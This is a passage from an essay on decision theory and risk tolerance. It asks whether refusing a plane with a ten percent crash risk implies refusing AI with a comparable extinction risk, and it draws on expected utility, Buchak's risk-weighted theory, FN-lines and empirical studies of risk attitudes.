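A ten percent estimate is different because even considerable doubt about the argument for it leaves a risk far above one in a million. If the argument is almost certainly sound, the estimate barely changes. Nobody can say that about an argument on AI, so suppose it has only a 50% chance of being sound. The first term alone then gives a risk of 5%. If the argument has a 1% chance of being sound, the risk is still at least 0.1%. For the risk to be as low as one in a million, the argument could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sound.

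Calling the estimate a guess therefore doesn't show that AI is as safe as a plane. To conclude that, you would need to be very confident that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong. Sometimes that confidence is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would take them seriously if they announced, without evidence, an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Whether the arguments about AI should be dismissed in the same way depends on their content and can't be decided by a formula.

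The correction also lowers extremely high estimates. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If there is a 10% chance that his argument is flawed, and the chance of doom in that case is 10%, the overall estimate falls to 91%.

### Do unknown odds call for more caution?

Under expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, the vagueness of a probability makes no difference in itself. Someone who gives equal credence to a risk of 10% and a risk of one in a million should act as if the risk were 5%, because the higher estimate dominates the average. Some forecasters combine opinions with a geometric mean instead, which would give only about 0.03%. The result therefore depends heavily on which average is used, and few people quoting these figures mention that choice.

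Most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains an unknown mix of the two colours. You win a prize if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people would rather draw from the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on. But preferring it for red implies that the second urn is less than half red, and preferring it for black implies that it is less than half black, which can't both be true. Ambiguity aversion can occur even when the hazard or the bet is very familiar.

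Critics regard the preference for the known urn as a mistake. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, pointed out that if you toss a coin to choose your colour, your chance of winning from the unknown urn is exactly one half, whatever the mix, so you have no reason to avoid it. Defenders answer that using a single probability implies knowledge you don't have. It can be reasonable to consider every probability that fits the evidence and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. That protects you if someone has rigged the urn, but it may mean giving up a large likely gain because of a remote possibility.

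I find neither position decisive for AI. Raiffa's coin depends on being able to bet on either colour, and nobody can hedge against extinction that way. Ambiguity aversion favours caution only if the consequences of holding back are better known than those of going ahead. If giving up advanced AI would leave us exposed to dangers it might have prevented, the odds are unknown on both sides.

Neither view implies that we may accept more risk because we know less about it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite say so either. They argue that people who want to restrict AI have to justify doing so. Price places the burden of justification on people who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does much more harm than a false alarm.

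### Applying the same rule to other hazards

Skeptics of AI risk sometimes reject vague estimates only when the estimates are high. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls any p(doom) a wild guess, yet considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison requires at least a rough estimate of both probabilities. The chance of a future nuclear war is also hard to estimate because it depends on politics and technology, so someone who ignores AI risk because its probability is unknowable can't use a probability to prioritize nuclear war.

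People who worry about AI face a similar problem. If vague but terrible possibilities demand caution, then polywater demanded it too, and heeding that warning would have stopped the experiments that showed there was nothing to fear. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny and come from leading scientists. The scientists' standing helps this argument, but the size of the probabilities is weaker support because the reliability of those estimates is in dispute.

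The nuclear regulators' response to the 1978 review is a useful precedent. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to state the wide uncertainty whenever they compared nuclear risks with others, but it also supported greater use of the method, for example to find which failures mattered most. After the Fukushima accident, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) still described such calculations as an important tool for the Commission's decisions.

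The commission kept regulating reactors even though it lacked a trustworthy accident rate. Anyone who thinks governments need one before they restrict AI has to explain why reactors are different. One possible answer is that regulators knew how a melted core could kill people, even though they didn't know how often that would happen, whereas people still dispute how AI would cause extinction. That is a better reason to treat the two differently than the vagueness of the numbers.

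## Does rationality require the same risk tolerance for every hazard?

Under British guidance, a new nuclear plant should expose the neighbour most at risk to no more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. A surgeon may operate on a dying patient who has only an even chance of surviving the operation. The patient's risk is thousands of times higher, but hardly anyone sees a contradiction. The plane question and the critics' replies about nuclear war both rest on the assumption that some differences in accepted risk are contradictions, and decision theory can help identify which ones.

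### The break-even probability

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires you to use one set of values and one set of probabilities in every decision. If a year of life is worth a certain amount to you when you choose a car, it has to be worth the same when you choose a surgeon. The theory doesn't specify an acceptable probability of death, and applying the same values everywhere usually makes different probabilities acceptable for different choices.

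To see why, take a choice with two possible results. If things go well, you gain B compared with declining. If disaster strikes, you lose L compared with declining. When the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of taking the risk is

(1 − p) × B − p × L.

Declining has a value of zero, because we measure gains and losses from there. The two options are equally good when

p* = B / (B + L),

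which is the break-even probability. You should take the risk if the chance of disaster is lower than p* and decline if it is higher. Only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters, so doubling both changes nothing.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi ride with your two closest family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If each of you has forty years left, or about 21 million minutes, and every minute is equally valuable, then B is 5, L is 21 million and p* is about one in 4.2 million, so the 1% risk is 42,000 times too high. The number of passengers makes no difference, because each would gain five minutes and risk forty years.

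If a flight is worth a thousandth of your remaining life to you, or about two weeks, the break-even probability of a crash is 0.001/1.001, just under 0.1%. A ten percent chance of crashing is about a hundred times higher than that, while the actual risk of about one in 8.3 million is far below it. Boarding at ten percent makes sense only if the trip is worth at least a ninth of your remaining life, or nearly four and a half years.

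The numbers are very different for an operation. A patient who expects to live one more year without surgery, and twenty if it succeeds, gains 19 years from success and loses one by dying during surgery. So p* = 19/20, and the operation is worth having if the chance of dying is below 95%.

| Choice | Gain if it goes well | Loss if it goes wrong | Break-even chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping the bridge | 5 minutes | 40 years | 1 in 4.2 million |
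| Taking the flight | 2 weeks | 40 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Having the operation | 19 years | 1 year | 95% |

The highest of these limits is about four million times the lowest, although they all value a minute of life equally. A person who applied a single limit of, say, 0.1% would value those minutes inconsistently. They would let the taxi jump at a risk of 0.05%, which shortens each passenger's life by an average of a week to save five minutes, but refuse the operation at a 1% risk of death and give up almost 19 expected years.

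People can reasonably disagree about the inputs to an expected utility calculation. A patient who wants above all to attend a daughter's wedding in six months may value the coming year much more than the nineteen after it, and so refuse the operation at a far lower risk than another patient would. Expected utility theory allows this as long as the patient's other choices reflect the same priorities.

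### Paying different prices for the same safety

Consistency does rule out paying very different amounts for the same reduction of the same harm. Suppose a road-safety programme can prevent one more death for every extra $2 million, and a rail-safety programme can do so for every extra $50 million. If the government moves $50 million from rail to roads, one more person dies on the railways and 25 fewer die on the roads, so the same total budget saves 24 more lives.

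The advantage shrinks as the government moves more money from railways to roads, because cheap road improvements run out and the railway cuts reach measures that save more lives per dollar than those cut first. The government should stop when the last dollar buys the same amount of safety in both programmes.

At that point the remaining risks may still be very unequal. If good brakes and signals make trains safe cheaply, but cars stay dangerous however much we spend, trains should end up much safer than cars. So we can't tell whether it is inconsistent to set a stricter limit for one hazard than for another without knowing what it would cost to reduce each risk further.

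Governments often fail this test, but some philosophers also reject it as an ideal. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) calls uniform standards for every sector a "technocratic dream". He argues that traffic safety is closely connected to town planning, workplace safety to labour law, and breast cancer screening to its psychological effects, so a single calculation for all of them would leave out much of what people care about.

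This is a good reason to doubt that two programmes offer the same benefit just because they save the same number of lives, but a weaker reason to stop comparing them. Anyone who wants to keep paying 25 times as much per life saved on the railways should be able to say what other benefit the money provides.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a harder case. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it in time. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the factory vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a one in 1,000 chance of dying, for an expected ten deaths. Sending him minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. An expected utility theorist can accommodate this by counting unfairness as a harm in itself, but would then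 have to decide whether avoiding it is worth about nine more expected deaths, and give it similar weight in other cases.

### Can a rational person give extra weight to the worst outcome?

Most defences of expected utility appeal to the long run. In one of Hansson's examples, a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation averages out, so choosing the lower expected number will almost certainly save lives. Hansson points out that this argument doesn't work for a single choice between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first option has half the expected deaths, but you can't know that it will turn out better. He adds that no series of decisions is long enough to average out a nuclear war, and the same is surely true of extinction.

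Other defences start from axioms about consistent preferences. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational people need only obey weaker axioms, which allow them to have an attitude to risk as well as values and probabilities. Two people may agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet differ in how much they care about the worse possibilities.

Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that improvement. Someone with r(x) = x maximises expected utility. Someone with r(x) = x² is cautious, because an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its value.

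Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so it narrowly beats the job. With r(x) = x², its value is

1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) ≈ 3.10,

and the job is clearly better.

We can apply the same rule to the earlier choices. Taking the risk is now worth −L + r(1 − p) × (B + L), and with r(x) = x² the break-even probability becomes

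p* = 1 − √(L / (B + L)).

The limit is about one in 8.4 million for the taxi, one in 2,000 for the flight and 78% for the operation. The cautious person accepts less risk in each case, but a single attitude to risk still gives limits that differ by a factor of millions.

In choices like these, an attitude to risk that gave the same limit for every hazard would have to treat any risk below the limit as if it were zero and any risk above it as if disaster were certain. With a limit of 0.1%, you wouldn't pay a penny to reduce your risk of death from 0.09% to zero. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that Buchak requires every possible improvement to count for something. Her theory therefore excludes this attitude.

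Easwaran extends the theory to people who give the worst outcome infinite weight. If staying at home were perfectly safe, they would refuse a flight with a one in a billion chance of crashing. They would also refuse the operation if it carried any risk of immediate death. This rule also sets the same limit for every hazard, but very few people would want to live by it.

Critics deny that Buchak's cautious people are fully rational. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an average gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. With r(x) = x², one bet is worth −$25 and a hundred are worth about $4,005, so the theory seems to justify both of his choices when the single bet is considered alone.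 Most small risks in life, however, belong to a long series, and anyone who keeps the whole series in mind should accept nearly the same bets as an expected utility maximiser. The theory then no longer supports the everyday caution that motivated it. This criticism has much less force for extinction, because that gamble cannot be repeated a hundred times.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that cautious people misjudge what their options are worth. Buchak illustrates this objection with a coin toss in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. A bet on heads pays 100 or nothing, a bet on tails pays the reverse, and not betting pays 50. Expected utility values all three options at 50. A cautious person who squares the probability of winning, r(x) = x², values each bet at only 25. The error for each option is the gap between its estimated value and what it pays. Whichever way the coin lands,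 the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for the cautious person. Buchak replies that the cautious person still won't choose an option that is worse however the coin lands. The result also depends on squaring the errors, because the unsquared errors total 100 in both cases.

Rachael Briggs raises the more practical problem that people who follow Buchak's theory can't easily break a complicated decision into parts, because the value of each part depends on the rest. Buchak thinks they can still simplify their decisions, but concedes that her critics have identified some drawbacks. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) add in *Risk writ large* that, once we describe the outcomes more fully, her model may favour risk-seeking in the Allais paradox, a standard example of people preferring a sure gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff.

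Expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both reject a universal limit, so neither supports the plane argument. Risk aversion also does not always favour caution about extinction. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that a risk-averse theory can recommend bringing extinction forward, because the worst possibility may be a long future full of suffering and a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst possibilities.

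### Limits that depend on how you divide the risk

Regulators sometimes limit accidents that kill many people by drawing an FN-line. For each number of deaths N, the line gives the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill at least that many. ONR's limit of one in 100,000 a year for accidents with 100 or more deaths is like a single point on such a line. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that these lines lead to inconsistent and sometimes unreasonable judgments.

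Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a worked example with a limit of 1/N accidents a year:

1. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years. This is exactly at the limit.
2. Another has an accident that kills 100 people once every hundred years. This is also exactly at the limit.
3. If a regulator treats them as one system and doubles the limit to 2/N, the combined system should be exactly at its limit too.
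4. But accidents that kill at least 10 people now happen 0.11 times a year, and the new limit is 0.2. The combined system uses only 55% of its allowance.

Treating the two parts as one system doesn't change the danger, but it would let the regulator allow accidents to become about 80% more frequent, even though it could allow no increase in either part separately.

This happens because the test result depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the line. A system that touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 100 is therefore rated as tolerable as the system with one 100-death accident per century. The first would kill an average of 5.2 people a year, and the second an average of one.

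Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm from accidents instead. Regulators who think that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each can count the single accident as a greater harm, as long as they do so everywhere. But requiring two borderline systems to be borderline when combined also rules out Buchak's theory, which allows someone to reject one bet but accept a hundred of them. If she is right, failing that requirement isn't enough to make a rule irrational, though ignoring most of the deaths a system causes would still be a serious defect.

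Limits on AI could have a similar problem if they apply to one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he wouldn't consider an extinction risk below 2% a good enough reason to halt AI development. Häggström, who discusses Aaronson's view, warns against using such a figure for each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would pass 50% with the 35th release. The regulators who certified Concorde avoided this mistake by starting with a total risk limit for the whole aircraft and dividing it among 100 possible failures.

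### The sheer size fallacy and its converse

Arguments that compare hazards often skip all of this and go directly from the size of one risk to a verdict on another. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls one version the sheer size fallacy:

1. X is accepted.
2. Y is a smaller risk than X.
3. So Y should be accepted.

Hansson's sheer size fallacy is to argue, for example, that you must accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more likely to kill you. You aren't choosing between the chemical and lightning, so the useful comparison is with other chemicals, or with doing without one. The converse sheer size fallacy is to argue that because X is not accepted and Y is a larger risk than X, Y should not be accepted either.

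Curry's *Fallacies of risk*, a blog post about climate change, excerpts Hansson's essay and notes that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of such fallacies. The same is true of AI. A supporter would commit the sheer size fallacy by arguing, "You live with the risk of nuclear war, and AI is less dangerous, so you should accept AI," while an opponent would commit its converse by arguing, "You would refuse a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing, and AI is at least as dangerous, so you should refuse AI."

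Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) explain in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that people, strictly speaking, accept options rather than risks. Each option comes with risks, costs and benefits, and whether it is acceptable depends on the alternatives.

Suppose the operation in the earlier example has a 50% chance of killing the patient. It is well worth having if the patient would otherwise live only one more year. But if a new drug offers the same twenty years with a 1% risk of death, the operation becomes a terrible choice, even though its risk hasn't changed.

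A passenger who refuses to board a plane with a 10% risk of death can usually take a later, far safer flight. If the plane were the last one out of a besieged city, and staying meant a 50% chance of death, boarding would be the cautious choice. Refusing an ordinary flight therefore shows only that a 10% risk is too high when safer flights are available.

### What survives of the plane argument

The plane is still a good counterexample to careless general rules. Anyone who says that a 90% chance of everything going well is reason enough to build advanced AI would, by the same rule, have to board a plane with those odds. Critics of worries about AI can likewise refute anyone who says that no risk of global catastrophe is ever acceptable. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did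 in 1914.

People on both sides should also be able to name the difference that justifies treating two hazards differently. Someone who refuses the plane but accepts AI at the same stated risk should explain why the risk is worth taking for AI and not for the flight. Someone who tolerates nuclear weapons but wants AI stopped should explain what makes AI worse or easier to stop. The difference has to be one they would also count in other cases. Saying "it's AI" is therefore not enough, and someone who accepts new medicines can't cite familiarity as the difference.

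Häggström names three differences between the taxi and the release of a powerful AI model. Nobody has a reliable probability of disaster for the AI, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks the passengers. He thinks all three call for more restraint with AI. The point about the stakes needs more support, because AI could also bring much larger benefits than saving five minutes, and if the gain and the loss grow in proportion, the break-even probability stays the same. Häggström has to show that the possible loss is larger relative to the gain than in the taxi case, which is plausible for one commercial product but less obvious for advanced AI as a whole.

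Defenders of AI most often point to its benefits, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does when he compares developing it to risky surgery. The break-even formula gives the minimum benefit that success must bring, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe, with both measured against carrying on without advanced AI. That minimum is 1/49 of the loss at Aaronson's figure of 2%, 1/9 at 10%, and 1/4 at Hinton's upper figure of 20%.

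## Do people and governments in fact treat risks consistently?

A consistent person can use the break-even formula to work out how much risk a benefit justifies. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much risk society accepts in practice. He assumed that people had settled on tolerable levels of danger by trial and error, so accident records would show what they find acceptable. He was inferring what people want from what they do, an approach economists call revealed preference.

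Starr concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that the risk people accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People still quote both conclusions.

The second finding would be odd if people maximised expected utility. When the benefit B is small compared with the possible loss L, the break-even probability B / (B + L) is almost exactly B / L, so doubling the benefit should only double the acceptable risk.

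### What happened to Starr's law

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed Starr's data. Part of his evidence for the third power was that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. But in 1967 miners would have earned about $2 an hour for perfectly safe work, so only their pay above $2 compensated them for danger. A miner who earns $3 instead of $2.50 gets only 20% more pay but twice as much extra pay for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2, risk rose in proportion to the extra pay, not its cube, as the break-even formula would predict. Even this relationship may be a coincidence, because large coal mines generally paid better than small ones and had fewer accidents.

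The rest of the evidence came from plotting the risks of various activities against their benefits. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's points by computer and found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by 3.5 if it was voluntary and by 64 if it was involuntary. Curves with such different slopes have to cross, so the ratio between them can't stay fixed at 1,000. If voluntary risks were 1,000 times greater at one level of benefit, the two would be equal at about five times that benefit.

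Otway and Cohen didn't propose these powers as a better law. Starr's involuntary curve rested on three points (cars, airliners and electric power), because he had placed the fourth, natural hazards, arbitrarily, without assigning it a benefit. Those three points were unreliable too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it, while the electricity industry's output suggested $100 at most. Under a cube law, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr was trying to explain.

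It is still plausible, as Otway and Cohen thought, that people tolerate more danger when they choose it and feel in control. But little evidence supports the figure of 1,000, so it is not a sound basis for calculating how much risk from AI the public would accept. Starr's categories don't fit the plane question either, because he put airline travel on the involuntary curve, whereas the question depends on the passenger being free not to board.

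Accident records also can't show what people believed at the time. Someone who drives a dangerous car may think it is safe, or may be unable to afford a safer one. Researchers have to study individuals to separate their attitudes to risk from their beliefs and budgets.

### Is a cautious person cautious about everything?

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked American students how likely they were to do 50 risky things, such as bungee jumping, cheating on an exam or co-signing a friend's car loan. The items covered money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. In each of these five domains, Weber and colleagues called a student risk-averse if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and risk-seeking if they scored more than one above. These labels compare students with one another, so they don't show whether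 any student had the same limit for every hazard, but the theory doesn't require that.

Of the 116 students they classified, none was risk-averse in all five domains and only four were risk-seeking in all five. Weber and colleagues concluded that risk taking is highly specific to the domain. Their full results look less chaotic, though, when we compare them with what would have happened if a student's attitude in one domain had nothing to do with their attitude in another:

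| Pattern across the five domains | Students | Expected if the domains were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Averse in all | 0 | 0 |
| Averse in some, neutral in the rest | 39 | 32 |
| Neutral in all | 41 | 19 |
| Seeking in some, neutral in the rest | 30 | 32 |
| Seeking in all | 4 | 0 |
| Averse in some, seeking in others | 2 | 33 |

Only two students were clearly cautious in one part of life and clearly reckless in another. Most people were typical in most domains and unusually cautious or reckless in one or two, so they did not treat every risk alike, but the pattern was far from random.

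These were students describing what they would probably do, whereas insurance choices involve real money. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) studied the deductibles households chose for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of each claim that the household pays itself, so a cautious household should choose a low one for both. The data did not fit a single level of risk aversion, and many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. However, the test assumes that households know how often they will make a claim. A family that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe would look more risk-averse when buying home insurance, even if its attitude to risk were the same for both.

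In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) set an easier test: whether people who took more risk than their coworkers in one benefit choice also did so in others. The study covered just under 13,000 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who had to choose among new benefit options in 2004. Each employee made five insurance choices (health, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability) and decided how to invest a retirement account.

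The employees' choices were fairly consistent. Their other insurance choices predicted each insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did. Their retirement account choices were only weakly related to their insurance choices, although the link was stronger among older, better-paid and more financially experienced employees. Just over 30% of employees made six choices that a single degree of risk aversion could explain. That figure is generous because the model allowed the general level of caution to differ between choices, as long as it shifted equally for everyone. All six choices were purely financial, and Einav and colleagues warn that people may be less consistent across choices that have less in common.

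### How one attitude can produce different behaviour

People who behave differently in different domains may still have one attitude to risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, write the idea as

risk taking = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk,

where b is how much weight the person gives to risk. Suppose Ann has b = 0.5 and rates everything from 0 to 10. She gives skydiving a benefit of 8 and a risk of 6, so its score is 8 − 3 = 5. She gives shares a benefit of 4 and a risk of 8, so their score is 4 − 4 = 0. Ann jumps out of planes and keeps her savings in the bank, and someone watching her would think she had two personalities. But she applies the same b to both.

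To test the idea, Weber and colleagues asked the students to rate the benefits and risks of all 50 activities, then estimated each student's b in each domain. Of the 116 students, 99 were put off by perceived risk in at least one domain and attracted by it in none. Only three were attracted by it in any domain. So the students who did dangerous things mostly thought them fairly safe or well worth the risk, and very few sought danger for its own sake.

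But b varied between domains. On average, perceived risk counted nearly three times as much in financial decisions as in decisions about health and safety, and students with a high b in one domain did not reliably have a high b in another. Some of this variation is surely noise, because each estimate used only ten activities. Still, the study is much better evidence that the students shared a dislike of perceived risk than that each student had the same b in every domain.

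The ratings may also depend on the choices. The students tended to rate more beneficial activities as less risky (the average correlation was −0.46), even though more dangerous options usually have to offer more to attract anyone. Perhaps someone who already likes skydiving plays down its dangers. If so, the formula can make almost anybody look consistent after the fact. Similarly, enthusiasm for AI may lead someone to report both high benefits and a low p(doom).

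### Is there a general willingness to take risks?

Psychologists have also looked for a general appetite for risk, comparable to general intelligence. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. For some measures, participants described themselves or reported how often they did risky things such as smoking. For others, they did tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

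Frey and colleagues did find a general factor in people's descriptions of themselves, and it extended to how often they said they did risky things. But those descriptions were only weakly related to how people behaved in the tasks. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, the general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the statistical model explained, and seven narrower factors, such as risk taking in traffic or with money, accounted for the rest. The general factor was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two scores of 109 people who took the tests again after six months.

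Later work has found less consistency. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures of risk preference was 0.17, so one measure typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. Measures that asked people to describe their own attitudes agreed better with each other, at 0.41. Unreliability in the measures explained very little of the disagreement, so Bagaïni and colleagues question whether they all measure the same thing.

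*General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) reports a survey of 760 people about how often they took various real risks. General risk preference predicted this on its own, but it no longer helped once the analysis included impulsivity, thrill-seeking and attitudes to particular kinds of risk. Attitudes to health risks and social risks did help. People seem to have a stable view of themselves as bold or careful that is a poor guide to what they will do about any particular hazard.

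### Risk takers and support for AI

For AI, people's view of their own general willingness to take risks does seem to matter. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, has surveyed eleven American adults a day since April 2024. Respondents rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", which is scored from −3 to +3. Among the 8,551 people who had answered by the end of May 2026, each extra point of willingness was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). At that rate, someone at the top of the willingness scale would be about two points more supportive than someone at the bottom.

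This is a correlation, and part of it may come from people who choose high numbers on any scale. Men were also more supportive than women, with average scores of 1.34 and 0.67. Supporting "further development" is also much vaguer than accepting a stated chance of extinction. But the result fits the idea that people disagree about AI partly because they differ in how much risk they tolerate in general, not only because they disagree about the facts. Even the people least willing to take risks were, on average, undecided about AI rather than opposed to it.

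However, risk tolerance is unlikely to explain why opinion has changed. Average support fell from 0.99 in the survey's first 30 days to 0.46 in its last 30. If willingness to take risks were the only cause, Americans' willingness would have had to fall by about two and a half points in two years, which is implausible for such a stable trait. They more likely came to see AI as less beneficial or more harmful.

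### What governments pay to save a year of life

Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses the charge that governments do no better than individuals, even though they have analysts and can compare programmes on paper. On this view, officials overreact to rare and conspicuous dangers such as nuclear accidents, and put too little effort into cars, diet and smoking. One possible cause is that small probabilities all feel alike. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within reason*, write that people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of one in 10 million from one 100 times larger, and that even scientists may not appreciate how much more they would gain by tackling the larger one.

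The best-known evidence is a list that Tammy Tengs and colleagues published in 1995 as *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*. They collected economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on industrial chemicals, and calculated what each one cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost. At the other extreme, some cost more than $10 billion per life-year. The typical figure depended heavily on the kind of measure:

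| Kind of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Controlling toxic substances typically cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as medical care did. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that allocating the same money better could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year in the United States.

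That estimate is much weaker than the list. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that many of the environmental rules in the calculation had never come into force. No money was being spent on those rules, so none could be moved to other uses. If regulators considered a rule that would cost billions per life-year and rejected it, their decision is evidence that they do pay attention to cost.

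The comparison also depends on whether analysts discount future benefits, which economists usually count for less than present ones. Many toxic substances cause cancer decades after exposure. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a year of life saved thirty years from now counts for less than a quarter of one saved today, so controlling such a substance looks over four times more expensive per year of life saved than it would without discounting. Counting only deaths also leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to wildlife, which are among the main reasons for environmental rules.

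These objections explain part of the gap, but the effects they describe would have to be very large to explain all of it. Discounting over thirty years explains a factor of four, while the gap between toxic substances and medical care is a factor of nearly 150. Differences between measures of the same kind are also harder to attribute to what the analysts left out. So the list is good evidence that the price of safety varies enormously, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many lives are lost.

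### Inconsistency as an accusation

Perfect consistency is rare in all of this evidence. Fewer than a third of Alcoa's employees passed a lenient test on six financial decisions, made with the prices shown. Hardly anyone is likely to pass a strict test covering AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and air travel, where the probabilities are disputed and most people have never had to make such choices.

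This makes inconsistency a weak accusation against one side of the AI debate. Suppose 70% of people who worry about AI treat other risks inconsistently, and so do 70% of people who don't worry. Finding an inconsistency in someone's views would then be no evidence about which side reasons better. A critic would have to show that one side is more inconsistent than the other, and none of these studies compared them. Critics can still point out a particular mistake and ask for it to be corrected, since common mistakes can still do harm. If the price list is even roughly right, ordinary inconsistency in public spending leads to avoidable deaths.

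Refusing to board a plane is also limited evidence of how a person would treat AI risk, because people's reactions to one danger only loosely predict their reactions to another. The size of the stakes seems to matter. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices across five kinds of insurance and found that the more cautious households remained so when the stakes were of similar size, but not when the stakes were very different. The gap in stakes between losing one's own life on a flight and human extinction is far larger than any gap between insurance policies.

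## Are dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control biases or good reasons?

How risky something seems often has little to do with how many people it kills. Car crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year and nuclear reactors hardly any, yet Americans tend to rate nuclear power as riskier. Psychologists have studied which features of a hazard produce such reactions since the 1970s, and dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control come up repeatedly.

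Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control all seem to apply to AI. If they are good reasons for caution, they could justify a stricter limit for AI than for another hazard with the same expected number of deaths. If they are biases, critics can use them to explain away much of the worry about AI.

### Thirty activities on nine scales

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, with three colleagues, gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon. The list included food colouring, skiing, handguns and nuclear power. Some people judged how much each item benefits society, and others judged how great a risk of death it carries. The least risky item scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky scored 20. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would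 have to be.

Finally, they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- how far personal skill or care can prevent death
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
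- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal

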